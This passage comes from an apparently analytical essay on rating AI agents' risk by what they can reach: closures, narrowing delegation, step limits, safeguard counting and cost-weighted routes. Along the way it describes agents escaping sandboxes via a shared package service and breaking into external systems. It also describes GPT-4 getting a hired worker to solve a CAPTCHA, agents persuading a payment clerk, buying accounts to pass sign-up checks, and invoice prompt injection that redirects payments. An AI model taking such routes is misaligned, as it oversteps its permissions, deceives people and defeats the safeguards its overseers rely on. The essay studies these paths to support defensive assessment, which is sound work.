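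### Steps that need two things at once

So far each arrow has started at a single point, but in a hypergraph an arrow can start from several. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) defines closure for hypergraphs. Let *A* be the set of capabilities that a system starts with. Its closure, cl(*A*), is the smallest set that contains *A* and also contains whatever an arrow produces whenever it contains everything that arrow requires. A program can compute the closure by starting with *A* and repeatedly adding what each arrow produces once the set contains everything the arrow requires, until nothing new appears.

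Spera's example is a travel assistant with 12 capabilities. It starts with two, understanding the request and reading the customer's profile. The first pass adds flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The profile and the two searches let the assistant find the best price, which leads to the bookings. The fifth and last pass adds package deals, which need a flight, a hotel and insurance.

Without the customer's profile, the assistant still gets the two searches and the visa check, but it can't find the best price, so it stops at four capabilities. In an ordinary graph with an arrow from each requirement, it could continue from the flight search alone and reach 11 of the 12 capabilities. The analyst could remove those arrows, but then the graph would miss the bookings that an assistant with the profile can make. Spera proves that no ordinary graph on the same points gives the right answer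 in both cases.

Two agents may therefore be able to reach a forbidden result together that neither can reach alone. For example, the invoice reader and the web researcher could together send a supplier's bank details to a stranger. An assessor who computes the two closures separately will miss this, so the assessor has to compute the closure of their combined capabilities whenever the two can share information.

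Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step with several requirements. The tasks were not attacks, so the figure doesn't show how often such steps protect anything important. But it suggests that a closure computed on an ordinary graph will often be larger than necessary, even if every arrow in the graph is real.

### Handovers that narrow access

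Each of these methods can only add to an agent's reach as the search moves outwards. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system in which reach can only stay the same or shrink from one agent to the next. It applies when a person delegates a task to an agent, which may pass parts of it to sub-agents. Each participant has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (*X*). At each handover, software outside the agents combines the scope of the agent that delegates with the scope of the receiver's role:

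(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The receiver keeps only the access that appears in both scopes and inherits every prohibition from either. A budget also limits access. Each resource has a rating between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do, and a participant can reach a resource only if its rating fits within the remaining budget.

Muruaga proves that each participant's reach is always a subset of the previous participant's. The intersection can't contain a resource that the previous scope lacked. The remaining budget can't grow either, because the ceiling never rises along the chain and each participant inherits the total already spent. The proof assumes that everyone uses the same damage ratings. Reach can stay the same at every handover, so a long chain isn't necessarily safe.

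In the earlier finance department scenario, the sub-agent could make the payment because the first agent's read-only restriction wasn't passed on with the request. Under Muruaga's rule, the sub-agent would have received only the access that both agents had, so the system would have refused the payment.

The choice between a union and an intersection therefore depends on whose rights the next participant uses. A request can extend the first agent's reach if the next participant acts on its own rights, as a confused deputy does, but not if it acts only on rights that the first agent also has. In the payment example, the company, not the agents, gives the clerk the right to pay, so Muruaga's theorem doesn't limit what an agent can get by persuading the clerk.

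The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. Muruaga tested the system on 544 data-stealing attacks from InjecAgent, a public benchmark, and it blocked all of them. When a single pair was missing from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The system also keeps a separate record of earlier actions for each session, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading a confidential file in one session and sending it out in another. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the design also depends on the system deciding on actions one at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents could each take half of a forbidden pair at the same moment.

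### Where closure stays useful

Closure can separate agents well if handovers narrow access and the assessor knows every connection. The company in the payment example could move towards both conditions. If it restricted the web researcher to a stored set of pages with no forms, only three agents would still have the payment in their closure. If the payment system also gave any request that began with an agent only that agent's rights, the invoice reader and the support agent would lose the payment from their closures too, leaving only the general assistant with it. The second change would be hard to make because the payment system doesn't record where the idea came from when the clerk reads a summary and types in a payment.

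An assessor can realistically know every connection only for systems they control. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a customer who wants to use a calculator from a manufacturer she doesn't trust. If she receives the code and starts the calculator herself, she knows it has only the connections she gives it, and her financial data can't leak back to the manufacturer. If the calculator is a service already running on the manufacturer's website, she can't tell what else it is connected to, so a conservative analysis has to assume it could pass her data to anyone. The company is in the same position with every website where the web researcher can fill in a form.

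## Why nearly everything becomes reachable for a networked agent

If a conservative analysis has to assume that any website could pass a request on to anyone, permission to fill in web forms may be enough to put almost everything in an agent's closure. Permission to send email would do the same. The argument for this has five premises:

1. An agent with an internet connection can contact some people and some services.
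2. Some of those people will act for the agent if it persuades or pays them, and some of the services sell new access or effects.
3. Those people and services, together with everyone they can reach in turn, can bring about almost any effect that a risk tier might depend on.
4. A conservative analysis counts a step as possible unless something rules it out.
5. A closure includes everything that an agent can reach by such steps, however many it takes, whatever they cost and however unlikely they are to work.

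Almost every effect is therefore in the closure of every networked agent, so a classification based on closures puts nearly all these agents in one class.

An assessor who uses closures has already accepted the last two premises, and an internet connection nearly guarantees the first. The doubtful premises are that people and services will act for an agent and that together they can do almost anything.

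### Hired people and bought services

Agents can already buy things. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and settings on 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions, in which the agents paid for data in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. In the payment tasks, a client set the budget, and the agents chose among simulated sellers and decided what to check before paying.

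AI can also persuade people to act. It outdid professional canvassers at raising real donations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), and it got more people to sign real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). A payment clerk is harder to persuade, since signing a petition carries little risk and a clerk who diverts a payment could be fired. But a conservative analysis would still count the payment as reachable, because it only requires that persuasion be possible.

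The closest published defence of the claim that people and services can do almost anything is a legal paper on agents that commission crimes, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026). Krook argues that an agent which hires people through online labour platforms gains all their physical abilities, so it can have a car driven or a parcel moved without a robot. It can even use their senses, for example by asking a courier whether the food smells bad. Krook's condition is that the user must first give the agent card details or a login. An agent without either would have to get money some other way, which a closure allows for because it sets no limit on the number of steps.

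*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that an agent can buy influence over other people and access that depends on someone's identity. The technical boundary around the agent's own software can't stop either. One of the paper's examples is RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people. According to the site's documentation, an agent can search for workers, post a job, accept an applicant, inspect evidence of the completed work and release the payment.

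An older case shows how much such accounts can leave out. During a safety evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block software. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring someone. The case is therefore poor evidence that the model would have found this route alone, but better evidence that the route exists, which is all that reachability requires.

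Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs publicly listed on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for software, although a person could also have used them. Some jobs involved creating accounts, posing as someone else or helping get past a login check, so some posters were trying to buy access.

However, posting a job didn't guarantee that anyone would do it. Only 37 jobs were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker hired. A shortage of willing workers probably wasn't the reason, since the listings drew 50,953 applications. Simple screening would also have removed some of the worst jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that flagged 52 of the 303, with one false alarm.

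Being able to hire people does not necessarily let an agent do everything. A stranger hired online can drive a car but has no more right to make the company's payments than the agent has. The collapse argument works only if the stranger can reach someone who has that right, perhaps by phoning the clerk.

### One shared point is enough

If the premises are true and the agents' requests all lead to some common point, such as a labour marketplace, then their closures all include everything reachable from that point. To prove this, let cl(*x*) be everything that *x* can reach, including *x* itself, and suppose agents *a* and *b* can both reach a point *h*.

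1. Agent *a* can reach anything that *h* can reach, by going to *h* first. So cl(*h*) ⊆ cl(*a*), and for the same reason cl(*h*) ⊆ cl(*b*).
2. Every point in cl(*h*) is therefore in both agents' closures. The two closures can differ only in points outside cl(*h*).
3. If cl(*h*) contains every point in the graph, no points remain outside it, so cl(*a*) = cl(*b*).

The proof also works when steps have several requirements, as in Spera's hypergraphs, because closure there still has the two properties the proof needs. A larger starting set never gives a smaller closure, and taking the closure a second time adds nothing. Reaching everything from one point is harder in a hypergraph, though, because that point has to lead to every requirement of every step.

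Tiers can collapse even if *h* reaches only the targets that the tiers depend on. Suppose a company's top tier includes any agent that can reach a misdirected payment, a leak of customer records or a deleted backup. If a marketplace leads to all three, every agent that can reach the marketplace is in the top tier.

The amount of access an agent starts with makes no difference either. An agent that can only send email has the same reach beyond the marketplace as one with forty tools, as long as one of its emails can lead to the marketplace. It also doesn't matter which websites agents start from, as long as the sites lead to the same place.

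In the payment example, every agent that reaches the payment does so through the clerk, except the general assistant. The closures of the other three aren't identical, because the web researcher's also includes the email account it would have to open before reaching the clerk.

### How much the classes tell apart

The loss from collapse can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose someone picks one of the five agents at random and reveals only its class. If that class contains a share *p* of the agents, the news carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a small class tells the listener more than a large one. The average over all the classes is

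*H* = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(1/*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents in class *i*.

The closure puts four agents in one class and the file sorter in the other. Learning that an agent can't reach the payment identifies it as the file sorter, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Learning that it can reach the payment rules out only the file sorter, which gives 0.32 bits. The average is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits.

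| Classification | Agents in each class | Bits, all five agents | Bits, the four that can reach the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared permissions | 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | 1.5 |
| Closure | 4, 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| First letter of the agent's name | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | 2 |

The declared tiers carry about twice as much information as the closure classes. All four agents that can reach the payment fall in the same closure class, so the closure doesn't help a reviewer decide which of them to examine first. The problem grows with the number of networked agents. If a company had 100 agents and could confine only one, the closure classes would carry 0.08 bits.

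A classification that gives more bits isn't necessarily better, as the last row of the table shows. The five agents' names all start with different letters, so sorting them by first letter gives the most information possible but is useless for judging risk. Some of the 1.52 bits from the declared tiers are also misleading, because the simple rule rated the invoice reader too low. The closure avoids this error, although it gives only half the information.

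A classification that puts every agent in one tier carries no information, but it would be correct if all the agents needed the same safeguards. The bits measure how finely a method sorts the agents, so an assessor still has to find out whether the differences matter.

### The same collapse in data labelling

Security researchers have already seen a similar collapse in information-flow control, which attaches a label such as "confidential" to data and to anything the data influences. A system can then block confidential material from leaving, even after a program has copied or rewritten it.

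A language model mixes everything it reads, so nobody can yet tell which input shaped which part of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the only safe approach is to give the output every label that any input had. The labels accumulate until every piece of data has all of them and tracking them is useless, which the paper calls label explosion. Its cause is close to premise 4, since the system assumes influence wherever it can't rule it out.

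*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, describes two ways to label data. A system can label a whole session by the most sensitive thing in it, which never underrates any data but gives everything in the session the same label. AgentKernel instead labels each remembered item separately. An attacker could still write text that hides where an item came from, so the design relies on a separate limit on the agent's actions to catch what the labels miss.

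How the agents communicate also affects how fast labels spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of five agents that shared tasks of 20 tool calls. Once an agent handled sensitive information, all its later actions were labeled sensitive. The researchers compared the share of tool calls labeled sensitive with the share in an ideal layout, where agents had only the direct links that the task needed.

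When four of 20 tool calls were sensitive, a star layout, which routes messages between agents through one central agent, did about five percentage points worse than the ideal, and a ring did about three points worse. A mesh, which links every agent directly to every other, matched the ideal because no agent had to handle messages meant for another.

The star, the ring and the mesh all have the same closures because every agent in each layout can reach every other. The simulation still showed differences between them because it tracked where information went during each task, while a closure includes everywhere it could go. But Gregory and colleagues conclude that a better layout can't prevent the loss entirely. Labels kept spreading even in the ideal layout, and the researchers see a need for safe ways to remove them.

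### Collapse without a network

The collapse argument starts from an internet connection, but the invoice reader has none and is still in the same closure class as the web researcher.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes the general problem using an Oracle, an AI system confined so that it can only answer questions. Even if the confinement is perfect, the answers affect the world, and a sufficiently skilled system might use them to trick or persuade the people in charge into giving it more control.

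The invoice reader would need much less skill. *A2AS* (2025), which proposes a security framework for agents, gives the example of an invoice with hidden text that makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Staff use the assistant's output to schedule payments and can't check every detail when there are many invoices. Nobody has to persuade the clerk, because the clerk already relies on the assistant's summary.

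Disconnecting agents from the internet would therefore not be enough to restore the differences between their closures. An assessor would also have to check who acts on what each agent writes. One design in the Oracle paper limits the system to a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. An invoice reader built this way might report only whether the account number on an invoice matches the company's records. It could no longer supply a false number, though it could still wrongly report a match.

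### Reaching a service and holding its powers

The step from "can contact a service" to "can do whatever the service can do" is the weakest part of the argument. A bank can move money out of any of its customers' accounts, but opening an account there doesn't give a customer control over anyone else's. If an assessor draws the bank as a single point, with arrows from the agent to the bank and from the bank to every account, the agent wrongly appears able to empty all of them.

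*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a model of how authority passes between programs, separates the authority to perform an action from the authority to cause it. A payment gateway moves a user's money because the user is entitled to cause that payment, although the user has no banking powers. In the model, the first request fixes what the whole chain may do. If a customer is entitled only to have a file converted, no later program in the chain can write to that file on the customer's behalf. Under this rule, the Tymshare compiler could not have overwritten the billing file, because the customer was not entitled to have it overwritten.

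Like Muruaga's system, *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for teams of agents, lets a handover keep or narrow authority but never widen it. It adds that an agent's authority at a given moment can be less than the chain of handovers allows. A credential that was valid yesterday therefore doesn't prove that the agent may use all of its powers today.

An assessor can include these limits by splitting the bank into points such as "the bank acting for customer A" and "the bank acting for customer B". An agent with its own account then reaches only the point for that account, so much of what seemed to follow from premise 3 no longer does. The assessor can do the same for any service that keeps its customers apart.

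The assessor needs a reason to believe that the service does this, and often has none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that passing authority along a chain isn't dangerous in itself, but that systems of agents often don't narrow the authority at each step. One remedy it describes is the macaroon, a credential to which each holder can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single permitted recipient, before passing it on.

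Splitting points also does little in the clerk's case, because the clerk pays with the company's authority, not the agent's. The distinction between contacting a service and having its powers therefore weakens the collapse argument for well-built services, but the argument remains strong for people whose job is to act on what others tell them.

### Each target and all targets together

A closure that contains everything is also easy to misread as meaning that the agent could do everything. It means only that each target has some route to it. The two claims differ in the order of their parts:

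- For every target *t*, there is a sequence of steps that reaches *t*.
- There is a sequence of steps that reaches every target *t*.

Suppose an agent has $25, enough to hire one person for one job. It can have a parcel delivered or a building photographed, so each result is in its closure, but it can't afford both.

An agent that can reach each target separately can reach all of them if its steps use nothing up. Spera assumes that a capability, once gained, stays available, so the agent can follow the route to one target and still have everything it needs for the next. Spera contrasts this with Petri nets, an older way of drawing processes in which a step consumes its inputs, so the first route may use up what the second one needs.

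Spera's assumption suits passwords and copied files, which an agent still has after using them, but it suits money and trust poorly. If the web researcher talks the clerk into one false payment and the company notices, the clerk will probably ignore the next email. If the clerk makes 1,000 payments a year of $10,000 each, all of them are in the web researcher's closure, so the possible loss appears to be $10 million, although the researcher might never manage more than one false payment.

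Two agents with the same closure can therefore differ greatly in the total harm they could do. To account for this difference, an assessor would have to track what each step uses up, which is generally much harder than computing a closure.

### The collapsed answer as a warning

A defender of closure can accept the whole argument and still hold that nearly every agent belongs in the same class. The web researcher could cause a misdirected payment, and an assessor who rated it harmless would be wrong. On this view, a method that spread agents over several tiers would make some of them seem safer than they are.

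Some safety researchers reason about worst cases in this way. Stix and colleagues define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which advanced AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They also count access the systems could acquire by themselves, as a closure does. They expect society to reach this state eventually unless it manages the pressures towards wider deployment.

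*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model inside an agent as untrusted and assuming nothing about how it will behave. It discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on evaluation tasks in separate sandboxes, used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with each other and get onto the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

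The package service was a shared point like the one in the proof. An assessor would have found the route by including the service in the analysis and conservatively assuming that it might forward requests. Listing only each sandbox's direct connections would have made the agents appear isolated.

The warning gives an owner little guidance about what to do next, because it hardly ever changes. Suppose the company requires a second signature on every payment. An agent would then have to mislead two people, which is much harder, but a conservative analysis assumes that it might succeed, so the payment stays in the agent's closure. If the company instead has the bank pay only accounts on an approved list, someone still has to be able to update the list, and the analysis adds an arrow to that person. A safeguard changes the result only if it makes a step impossible, and few safeguards that involve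 people do.

The same caution applies to the file sorter, which the closure puts in a class of its own only if its confinement holds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. The paper replies that the package service incident shows the need for better confinement, not that confinement can't work. But it also says that any guarantee depends on the sandbox and the other trusted parts of the system working correctly.

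An assessor who won't assume that the file sorter is cut off from the network has to add an arrow between them. This puts all five agents in one class, so the classification gives 0 bits of information about how they differ.

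## Limiting the number of steps

A closure treats a route of forty steps exactly like a route of one. An assessor who wants to tell the agents apart again can set a limit, *k*, and count only what each agent can reach in at most *k* steps. This is bounded-depth reachability. It keeps the first *k* terms of the sum that defines the closure and drops the rest:

*B*ₖ = *R* ∪ *R*² ∪ … ∪ *R*ᵏ

The assessor can use the same search that finds the closure and stop it after *k* passes. This must be a breadth-first search, in which each pass finishes before the next one starts. The number of the pass in which a point first appears is then the length of the shortest route to it, so one full search gives the answer for every *k*.

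*K-Reach* (Cheng, Shang and colleagues, 2012) presents a fast way to check whether one point in a large network can reach another within *k* steps, with ordinary reachability as the special case in which *k* is infinite. A finite limit makes the problem harder. A program computing a closure can save work by merging any group of points that can all reach one another, but merging hides the steps inside the group, which have to be counted when there is a limit.

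In the payment example, only the general assistant reaches the payment at *k* = 1. The invoice reader and the support agent reach it at *k* = 2, since each needs one step to the clerk and another from the clerk to the payment. The web researcher reaches it at *k* = 3, by opening an account, getting an email to the clerk and persuading the clerk. The file sorter doesn't reach it at any *k*.

If the assessor classifies agents by the smallest *k* at which they reach the payment, the five agents fall into four classes. An agent's class then carries 1.92 bits on average, compared with 0.72 for the closure and 1.52 for the declared tiers. The order also looks reasonable. The invoice reader is now in the same class as the support agent instead of the file sorter, and the web researcher ranks below both.

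The case for a limit is that every extra step can fail. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a sensor network, where a message may get lost each time one device passes it to the next. But steps differ in how often they fail. The support agent's email always reaches the clerk and the clerk nearly always refuses, yet the email and the clerk's response count as one step each.

### How quickly reach grows

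In a densely connected network, even a small *k* may include almost everything. Researchers have measured this kind of growth in npm, a public registry of reusable JavaScript code. An npm package can require other packages, which may require others, and npm installs them all automatically. Their code runs with the full powers of the application that uses them, so a malicious change to one package can affect every package that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

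Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, analysed 676,539 packages with data up to April 2018. An average package directly required 2.8 others, up from 1.3 in 2011. Counting indirect requirements, anyone who installed it had to trust 79 other packages. If every package required 2.8 others and none overlapped, a package would reach 2.8 others in one step, about 11 within two, about 33 within three and about 94 within four. Each of the five most influential packages was required, directly or indirectly, by between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry.

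The registry has grown enormously since then. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) gives 462,000 packages in April 2017 and 4.875 million in October 2024. Yet *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) still quotes the average of 79, and other recent studies measured different things:

- Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, found an average of 83.7 requirements, 30.9 of them direct, for 50 popular packages. These figures include tools that only a package's developers need, which the 2019 average leaves out.
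- He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, found that 26% of the software projects they sampled from GitHub had at least 498 direct and indirect requirements.
- Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, found that 61.3% of 1,077,946 packages required at least one other. They also counted requirements level by level for the 24,882 packages affected by the most widespread flaw. These packages had 812 requirements on average, and the numbers peaked four to six steps away.

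The packages that Robinson and colleagues counted by level are much more connected than typical ones. Also, npm installs a package's requirements without asking anyone, whereas many of an agent's steps need a person to cooperate. So the figures can't show how fast an agent's reach grows, but they show that a few links per point can produce a very large reach within a handful of steps.

For agents, the main danger is a shared point such as a labour marketplace. If an agent can reach the marketplace in two steps, and every target is at most three steps from the marketplace, the agent can reach every target within five steps. A limit of five or more then puts all such agents back in one class. Cheng and colleagues describe the same effect in social networks, where a search that starts from a celebrity can cover a considerable part of the network within three steps. In the small payment example,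 raising the limit from one step to three increases the number of agents that can reach the payment from one to four, which is all that can reach it under any limit.

### When one step becomes two

The number of steps also depends on how the assessor divides the path. The example counts submitting a web form as part of opening the email account. If another assessor counted it as a separate step, the web researcher would need four steps instead of three. If someone else counted everything up to the clerk's inbox as a single step, "contacts the clerk", the web researcher would need only two, the same as the support agent. With a limit of three, the web researcher can reach the payment under every count except the one with four steps, although the agent and the company are the same.

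Under a step limit, a company could lower an agent's tier by sending its requests through a forwarding mailbox, which adds a step but no protection. A closure, which has no such limit, avoids this problem because an extra point in the middle of an arrow makes the routes through it one step longer without breaking any of them.

A fixed rule for what counts as a step would help. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* draws arrows only between agents and does not show a shared file as a separate point, so each step is a handover from one agent to another. To apply this rule to the web researcher, an assessor would still have to decide whether the email provider and the company's filter are agents.

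### Counting unknown flaws

Early measures of network security had similar shortcomings. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues review some that rated a network by the length of its shortest attack path, the number of such paths or the average length of all paths. They object that these measures generally ignore differences between the flaws along a path. Their own measure, first proposed in 2010, counts the different unknown flaws an attacker needs.

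A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that a system's defenders don't know about, so they have had no chance to fix it. If two networks have no known flaws, a scanner will pass both, and its results won't show which is safer. Wang and colleagues assume that any service might have an unknown flaw, which means an attacker could break into either network. They then compare networks by *k*, the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws the attacker would have to exploit. Here *k* is a result, not a limit that the assessor chooses. A network with a higher *k* is safer because an attacker is less likely to have that many different flaws available at once, all usable against the same network.

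Their main example has two computers behind a firewall. Host 1 runs a web server and a remote login service called ssh. Host 2 runs only ssh, and the firewall blocks outside requests to it. The attacker starts outside and wants full control of host 2. The administrator can choose between two policies for host 1's own filter:

- Policy 1 accepts all requests.
- Policy 2 lets only certain addresses use ssh on host 1, and the attacker's isn't one of them.

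| Attacker's route | Distinct flaws, policy 1 | Distinct flaws, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ssh on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | 1 | 2, because the filter must fail too |
| Firewall, then ssh on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest number (*k*) | 1 | 2 |

Under policy 1, the attacker can use a single flaw in ssh to take over host 1 and then host 2. The flaw counts once because both machines run ssh, so the attacker doesn't need to find a new flaw to get into the second. Policy 2 prevents this and raises *k* from 1 to 2. Counting steps would not show the improvement, since the shortest route takes two break-ins under either policy.

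In general, let *D*(*q*) be the largest number of unknown flaws on route *q* of which no two count as the same. Then for a target *t*,

*k*(*t*) = min { *D*(*q*) : *q* is a route to *t* }

Wang and colleagues also count two flaws as one if a service has so little isolation that breaking into it immediately gives the attacker full control of the machine. Flaws that are already public don't count, so *k* is 0 if an attacker can reach the target using only those.

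This definition solves much of the redrawing problem, because splitting one break-in into two smaller moves doesn't change *k* as long as both moves use the same flaw. The assessor still has to judge whether two flaws are the same, but this is often easier to check than what should count as one step.

### Why the exact number is hard to find

The difficulty comes from steps with several requirements. If an attacker must meet 20 conditions to take over a machine and can meet each in two ways, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The assessor can't choose the best way to meet each condition separately, because one flaw may help meet several conditions but count only once.

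Wang and colleagues prove that finding the exact *k* is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every large network. They start from the problem of finding the attack with the fewest steps, which earlier researchers had proved NP-hard. They add a new unknown flaw to each step, which the attacker must exploit first. The smallest number of flaws needed then equals the smallest number of steps, so a fast way to find the first number would also solve the older problem. A step limit is therefore also hard to apply exactly if steps have several requirements and the assessor counts every move instead of every pass.

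Checking a threshold is much easier than finding the exact number. To check whether an attacker needs at least three flaws out of 100, a program only has to try the 100 single flaws and the 4,950 pairs. This check may be all an assessor needs to assign risk tiers. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues check a threshold without first mapping every possible attack, which is often infeasible for a large network. Their method checks whether *k* meets a minimum, then estimates an upper limit, and works out the exact number only if that limit is low enough.

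The results can be surprising even in small networks. In one of the case studies by Wang and colleagues, an attacker needs two unknown flaws to take over a server. Depending on its location, a backup server could leave *k* at two because the same flaw opens both servers, lower it to one by giving the attacker an easier way in, or raise it to three because the attacker needs an additional flaw to reach the backup.

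These are worked examples, and the evidence for the measure is mostly the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues explain that testing it properly would require records of attacks together with detailed descriptions of the networks, which researchers lack. A *k* of three or four also doesn't make a target safe. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four different zero-day flaws to spread.

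### Counting an agent's safeguards

An assessor can apply the same idea to agents by counting safeguards instead of software flaws. A safeguard here is anything that must fail before an agent can get through, such as a filter, a sandbox or a person's judgement. The assessor assumes that any safeguard might fail and looks for the route that requires the fewest independent safeguards to fail.

| Agent | Safeguards that must fail | Number |
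|---|---|---|
| General assistant | None, within its $200 limit | 0 |
| Invoice reader | The clerk's judgement | 1 |
| Support agent | The clerk's judgement | 1 |
| Web researcher | The email provider's sign-up check, the company's filter, the clerk's judgement | 3 |
| File sorter | Its confinement, then the web researcher's three | 4 |

The file sorter's number assumes that escaping its confinement would give it only the web researcher's abilities. Counting safeguards still produces four classes and 1.92 bits, even though it allows for the same escape that put all five agents in one closure class. Drawing the web form as a separate step makes no difference, because the extra step adds no safeguard.

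A second signature on payments, which left the closure unchanged, can also raise the count. If the second signer decides independently, each agent's number rises by one. If the signer only compares each payment with the invoice reader's summary, the support agent's number still rises to 2, because its false request wouldn't match the summary. But the invoice reader's number stays at 1, because one false summary would mislead both people, much as one flaw in ssh opens both computers.

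The assessor still has to choose which failures to allow for. Wang and colleagues warn that if an assessor assumes a malicious insider on every machine, no network passes even the lowest threshold. They call this the safest and easiest assumption but also the least helpful, because nothing the owner does can improve the result. An assessor who assumed that every employee already worked for the agent would have the same problem.

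### One person behind several safeguards

The analogy with software flaws is weakest where people are involved. An assessor can often see that two machines run the same program, but will find it harder to see that two safeguards depend on the same person. Zimmermann and colleagues describe how an attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, to share the right to publish new versions, then removed the maintainer and became the package's only owner. Persuading one person gave the attacker both access and a way to remove someone who could have objected.

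A stolen account can have a similar effect. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used npm package, from its lead maintainer's account. One defence is to refuse any release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases had. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found that this check would have accepted one of the malicious versions if it compared releases only within the same maintenance line. That version named the same account as the genuine release before it.

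Counting the people behind the safeguards therefore often gives a smaller number than counting the safeguards. In the 2019 npm study, the 79 packages that an average installation relied on had only 39 maintainers, and 20 maintainer accounts together could reach more than half the registry. In the payment example, suppose the company adds a list of approved bank accounts but lets the clerk edit it. An agent that persuades the clerk also gets past the list, so the clerk and the list should count as one safeguard. The assessor can catch such cases by recording who can change or switch off each safeguard.

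An agent can also be the shared weakness. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access. If the agent under assessment can influence the approving agent, for example by writing a file the approver reads, the approval isn't an independent safeguard.

Even safeguards that depend on different people may fail together. An attacker usually has to find each software flaw separately, but a persuasive agent can use the same skill on everyone. A model that can mislead the clerk can probably mislead the manager too, so requiring the manager's approval as well may protect the company less than one would expect from an added step.

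The count also gives every safeguard equal weight. Wang and colleagues do the same for unknown flaws because they assume nobody can measure how likely each one is, though they suggest weights as a natural extension. Assessors often know more than that about an agent's safeguards. Getting past the sign-up check costs only about $0.26, so the check is similar to a publicly known flaw, which Wang and colleagues wouldn't count. If the check isn't counted, the web researcher's number falls from 3 to 2. The assessor then has to decide how cheap or easy a safeguard must be to get past before it stops counting.

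## Weighting steps by cost

An assessor can assign a cost to every step to help decide how easy a safeguard must be to bypass before it stops counting. Comparing the total cost of each route then shows the lowest-cost route to each target. Cost-weighted reachability is what an agent can reach within a stated budget.

Let *c*(*e*) be the cost of step *e*, which is never below zero. The cheapest cost from agent *a* to target *t* is

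*d*(*a*, *t*) = min { total of *c*(*e*) over the steps *e* in *q* : *q* is a route from *a* to *t* }

and it is infinite if no route exists. The set that the agent can reach within budget *B* is

*W*(*a*, *B*) = { *t* : *d*(*a*, *t*) ≤ *B* }

Raising the budget can add targets but never removes any. If every step has a finite cost, a large enough budget includes the whole closure. If every step costs $1, a budget of $3 includes every target the agent can reach in at most three steps.

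Prices also depend less on how the assessor draws the graph than step counts do. Splitting one step into two doesn't change the route's total price as long as the two new prices add up to the old one. If a company adds a free forwarding mailbox, the route gains a step but costs the same.

### Finding the cheapest route

Suppose an agent wants to get a message to a clerk and has these options, with invented prices.

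| Step | Price |
|---|---|
| Agent pays for a phone verification code | $1 |
| Agent buys a ready-made email account | $5 |
| Agent sends a courier to the clerk | $25 |
| Agent uses the code to open an account through a paid helper | $2 |
| Agent emails the clerk from the account | $0 |

The usual method is Dijkstra's algorithm. It keeps the lowest total weight found so far for each point. It repeatedly takes the unsettled point with the lowest total, makes that total final, and checks whether going through the point lowers the total for any other point.

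| Point settled | Final price | Lowest prices so far for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $0 | Code $1, account $5, clerk $25 |
| Code | $1 | Account $3, clerk $25 |
| Account | $3 | Clerk $3 |
| Clerk | $3 | None left |

A point's settled price is final. Any other route to that point would have to pass through an unsettled point that costs at least as much, and later steps can't lower the total. An assessor with a budget can stop as soon as the next point's price exceeds it. With $2, for example, the agent gets only the code.

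The cheapest route to the clerk takes three steps and costs $3, while the courier takes one step and costs $25. A step limit of one would therefore drop the $3 route and keep the courier.

The method fails if some steps earn money, because a later step could then reduce the total cost. An agent that can repeat a profitable job could in principle pay for anything, whatever budget its owner set. The assessor therefore has to include in *B* both what the owner provides and whatever the agent could earn or receive.

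### Purchases that serve two purposes

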